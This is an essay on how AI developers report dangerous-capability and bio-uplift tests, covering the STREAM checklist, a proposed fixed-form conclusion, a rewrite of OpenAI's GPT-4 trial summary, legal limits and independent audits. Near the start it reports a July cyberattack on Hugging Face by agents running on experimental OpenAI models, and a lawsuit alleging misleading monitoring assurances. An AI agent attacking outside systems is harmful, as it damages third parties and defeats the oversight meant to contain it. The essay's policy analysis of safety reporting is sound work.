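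OpenAI denied this. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It judged from indirect tests that this model couldn't, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. OpenAI clarified the wording in the safety report it released with the model. Even if OpenAI had always intended this interpretation, readers couldn't have known that beforehand. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

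California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The suit follows a July cyberattack in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments.

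These are allegations, and they concern safeguards rather than the results of a capability test. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. The lawsuit suggests that older consumer law can apply to misleading safety claims even where a dedicated AI law is too narrow. Florida has also sued OpenAI for allegedly concealing risks, but *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, focuses on harm to ChatGPT's users, including children.

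### What STREAM asks a report to contain

STREAM is a more detailed proposal for reporting risk tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They cite CONSORT as an example of a reporting standard that helped another field. Their checklist has 28 items in six groups:

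- **The danger:** what threat the test is relevant to, which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying ability, and a sample question.
- **The test:** how many questions it has, and how people or software marked the answers.
- **The model:** which version the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and what the testers did to bring out its full ability.
- **The scores:** typical and best results, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs.
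- **The comparison:** how well people did on the same test, or why a human comparison wasn't suitable.
- **The conclusion:** how it follows from the evidence, what would prove it wrong, and whether the developer wrote that down in advance.

The last group also covers how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone disagreed about them. Trial reports rarely include either, but both would help in AI risk summaries because developers often test models under commercial deadlines.

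McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template for developers writing a report, and a separate scoring guide for outsiders. The guide divides each item into "minimum" elements and further ones for "full credit". When Reed and colleagues applied it, they counted an item as partly satisfied if the report included all the minimum elements, and fully satisfied if it also included all or most of the others. A developer can withhold a dangerous detail if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints a statement from that body.

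Some developers already provide parts of what a rule could require. Reed and colleagues found that Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro's virology scores, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not for theirs.

STREAM has two limits as a remedy for spin. Its first version covers sets of questions that the model answers, and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. STREAM also assesses the quality of reporting, not whether the developer interpreted the risk correctly. A report could satisfy every item and still summarise an inconclusive trial as "no meaningful uplift", much as an abstract can satisfy the CONSORT checklist and still recommend a treatment that failed.

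### A form for the conclusion

A rule could deal with the conclusion directly by requiring a short statement with fixed parts. Some parts come from STREAM, and the others are inferences from the medical evidence.

| Part of the statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Smallest uplift that would matter, fixed before testing | McCaslin and colleagues ask which results would rule a danger in or out; medical trials use the same idea |
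| Main result, with its confidence interval | McCaslin and colleagues; CONSORT 2025 |
| Largest uplift the test could not rule out | Inference from inconclusive drug trials |
| Known reasons the test may understate ability | Inference, building on the STREAM items about the model |
| Every planned test | Inference from trial registration |
| "No meaningful uplift" only if the whole interval is below the threshold | Inference from non-inferiority trials |

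For an uplift trial, the statement could read:

> We tested whether (type of people) could do (task) better with the model than with the internet alone. Before testing, we decided that an uplift of *M* or more would matter. People with the model scored *U* higher (95% confidence interval *L* to *H*). We could not rule out an uplift as large as *H*. The test may understate what the model can do because (specific reasons). We planned (number) tests and list every result in (place).

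The interval would then determine the last sentence:

| Where the interval lies | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| *H* is below *M* | "We found no meaningful uplift on this task." |
| *L* is below *M*, but *H* is not | "The test did not settle whether the model gives meaningful uplift." |
| *L* is at or above *M* | "The model gave meaningful uplift on this task." |

The words "on this task" are there because a trial of written plans can't show what people could do in a laboratory.

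Under this rule, if the true uplift is exactly *M*, a developer has about a 2.5% chance of wrongly reporting no meaningful uplift. The chance rises if the developer can run several trials and publish only the most reassuring one. With five independent trials, it is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. The statement therefore needs to list all planned tests. A developer with several tests would also have to name the main one in advance or meet the standard on all of them.

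### The GPT-4 trial, rewritten

OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 shows how much the form would change a summary. The left-hand column gives OpenAI's main claim and its qualification.

| OpenAI's summary | Rewritten in the required form |
|---|---|
| "GPT-4 provides at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy", an uplift "not large enough to be conclusive" | We tested whether 50 biologists and 50 students could write more accurate plans for making a biological threat with GPT-4 and the internet than with the internet alone. We did not decide beforehand how large an uplift would matter. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 (95% interval about −0.2 to 1.9), and students 0.25 points higher (interval to be added). The trial could not rule out an uplift of 1.9 points for biologists. It may understate what GPT-4 can do, because participants had at most five hours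 and the students' version refused dangerous requests. We made 50 comparisons and list them all in an appendix. The trial did not settle whether GPT-4 gives meaningful uplift. |

The interval for biologists is an estimate based on OpenAI's footnote about total accuracy, and OpenAI could replace it with the exact figure.

The rewritten version is much longer, and a press officer would want one sentence to quote. A rule could require the summary to begin with this sentence: "Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 (95% interval −0.2 to 1.9), so the trial did not settle whether GPT-4 gives meaningful uplift." It is only a little longer than OpenAI's version, and a journalist who copied it would also report the uncertainty.

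Suppose OpenAI had set a threshold of one point, roughly the 10% of the scale that Amazon's researchers later used. The result would still be inconclusive, because the interval includes one point. With 25 biologists in each group and scores this variable, OpenAI would have had less than a 50% chance of ruling out a one-point uplift, even if the model gave no uplift at all. An 80% chance would have required about 57 biologists in each group, or about 225 if the true uplift was half a point.

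This is a real drawback, especially for trials with experts, and it would lead to many inconclusive results. But an inconclusive result wouldn't have to stop a release. A developer could say it didn't know and add safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

### Boilerplate and convenient thresholds

Companies tend to turn required text into boilerplate. The explanation of why a test may understate ability is the easiest to reuse, because a lawyer could write "testing may not reveal all capabilities" once and paste it into every system card. A rule should therefore require facts about the particular test, such as how many hours participants had or whether the model refused requests. The numbers are harder to reuse because they have to change with each test.

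A more serious problem is that developers could choose thresholds they expect to pass. If OpenAI had set its threshold at two points instead of one, the estimated interval for GPT-4 would have been just below it, and the rule would have allowed "no meaningful uplift". Fixing the threshold in advance stops a developer from fitting it to the result, but not from choosing a generous one. For example, even perfect plans couldn't reach Anthropic's upper threshold for Opus 4.

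SB 53 gives only partial protection. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can see that a threshold has changed. But the developer still chooses the threshold. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically lets companies adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", as long as they follow it and are honest about it.

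A regulator could set the thresholds itself, but it would need expertise and would have to update them as tests change. A less demanding option is to make developers explain each threshold in terms of harm and check that a dangerous model could reach it. Developers could still argue for a lenient threshold, but they would have to do so publicly, before they knew the test result.

### Secrecy and tests without an interval

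Some details of these tests could help an attacker, and SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect public safety, security or trade secrets. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Most of the proposed statement would need no redaction, since thresholds and confidence intervals contain no instructions for making a weapon. The list of planned tests is more sensitive because it could reveal which steps the developer considers hardest. A developer could give those tests general names and have an outside body confirm that the list is complete, in line with STREAM's approach to sensitive details.

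The form also assumes that the developer measured uplift, but many developers don't. They may rely on question sets or the opinions of experts who have tried the model. A question set can produce a confidence interval for the model's score, but that interval doesn't measure how much the model would help a person. Expert opinions may produce no useful interval.

In these cases, an honest developer would write "We did not measure uplift" and then describe what it did instead. The developer could still conclude that the risk is low, but it would have to present this as a judgement, state how many people made it and report any disagreement. It couldn't use the phrase "no meaningful uplift", because that sounds like the result of a measurement.

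A test in which no one succeeds still has a confidence interval. If 20 novices use a model and none completes a dangerous task, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 15% for their true success rate. A developer should report that limit as well as the zero. Both figures describe what people can do with the model, and measuring how much the model helps them would require a comparison group.

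### Would required wording survive in an American court?

The First Amendment limits what American governments can force companies to say. Developers have already challenged disclosure rules on constitutional grounds. At the end of 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that the law unconstitutionally forces it to reveal trade secrets.

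Courts are more willing to accept required disclosures of facts than of opinions. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertisements to prevent deception. In a later case brought by the National Association of Manufacturers, a federal appeals court rejected a rule that required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be" free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court left most of the underlying reporting duty in place. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against a state law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

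These cases suggest that requiring the numbers would be easier to defend than requiring the final sentence. An estimate and its interval are facts about a test that the developer chose to run. But a developer could object that "did not settle whether the model gives meaningful uplift" is the government's opinion, because people can disagree about what is meaningful. The objection is weaker because the developer would have chosen the threshold for meaningful uplift itself, but it might still succeed.

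Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by making the form optional. For example, SB 53 could treat a statement as reasonable if the developer followed the form accurately. That would clarify the good-faith exception and give developers a reason to use the form. A state could also let developers write their own conclusions and act only against misleading uses of "no meaningful uplift". Governments have more freedom to restrict misleading commercial speech, though developers might argue that a system card is scientific rather than commercial.

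State rules also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A short six-part form adds little burden, but running a trial large enough to pass it adds considerably more.

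### Would readers notice?

The medical evidence gives little reason to expect an added caveat to help much. Clinicians were about equally confident in a review's results whether or not its abstract included a sentence or two on limitations. The drug facts box, which is a table of results rather than a caveat, did much better.

The proposed form has a better chance of working than a caveat because it would replace the reassuring sentence instead of following it. A reader of the rewritten GPT-4 summary never sees the phrase "at most a mild uplift". But nobody has tested this wording, and many readers won't know what a confidence interval is. The sentence on the largest uplift the test could not rule out may help them, since it puts the upper end of the interval into words. It could also alarm them if they mistake the upper limit for the expected effect, though giving the main result first should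 make that less likely.

Stricter rules might also lead developers to say less. In comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, readers debated whether penalties for misleading statements discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk. One commenter thought the penalty would do more good than harm as long as the law also made developers say enough about the risk. That seems right, and it supports using a form that requires specific results, since the easiest way to comply with a ban on misleading claims is to make no claims at all.

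### Outside review

Governments could instead have independent reviewers check what developers write. Illinois went further than California on this with a law signed in July 2026 that requires large AI companies to have yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final version only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors took part.

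What the auditors check matters as much as their independence. Under the California draft, auditors were to assess whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. A developer could pass such an audit by running every test it had promised and still overstate the results in its summary, so auditors would need explicit instructions to compare the summary's conclusion with the data.

With enough access, outside reviewers could find problems that no required wording would reveal. They could test the model to see whether the developer had underestimated its ability, or look for an unfavourable trial missing from the list. The FDA plays a similar role for drugs, and its reviewers judged some antidepressant trials less favourably than the published articles did. But reviewers can make mistakes or depend on future work from the companies they review.

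Review would work best together with required wording. Medical journals had more success when editors enforced a list of specific items than when they sent authors general advice about spin. An auditor could argue indefinitely with a developer about whether a summary is "fair". It is much easier to check whether the developer set its threshold before the trial and whether the upper end of the interval is below that threshold. The auditor could then spend more time on the harder question of whether the testers got the model to perform as well as it can.
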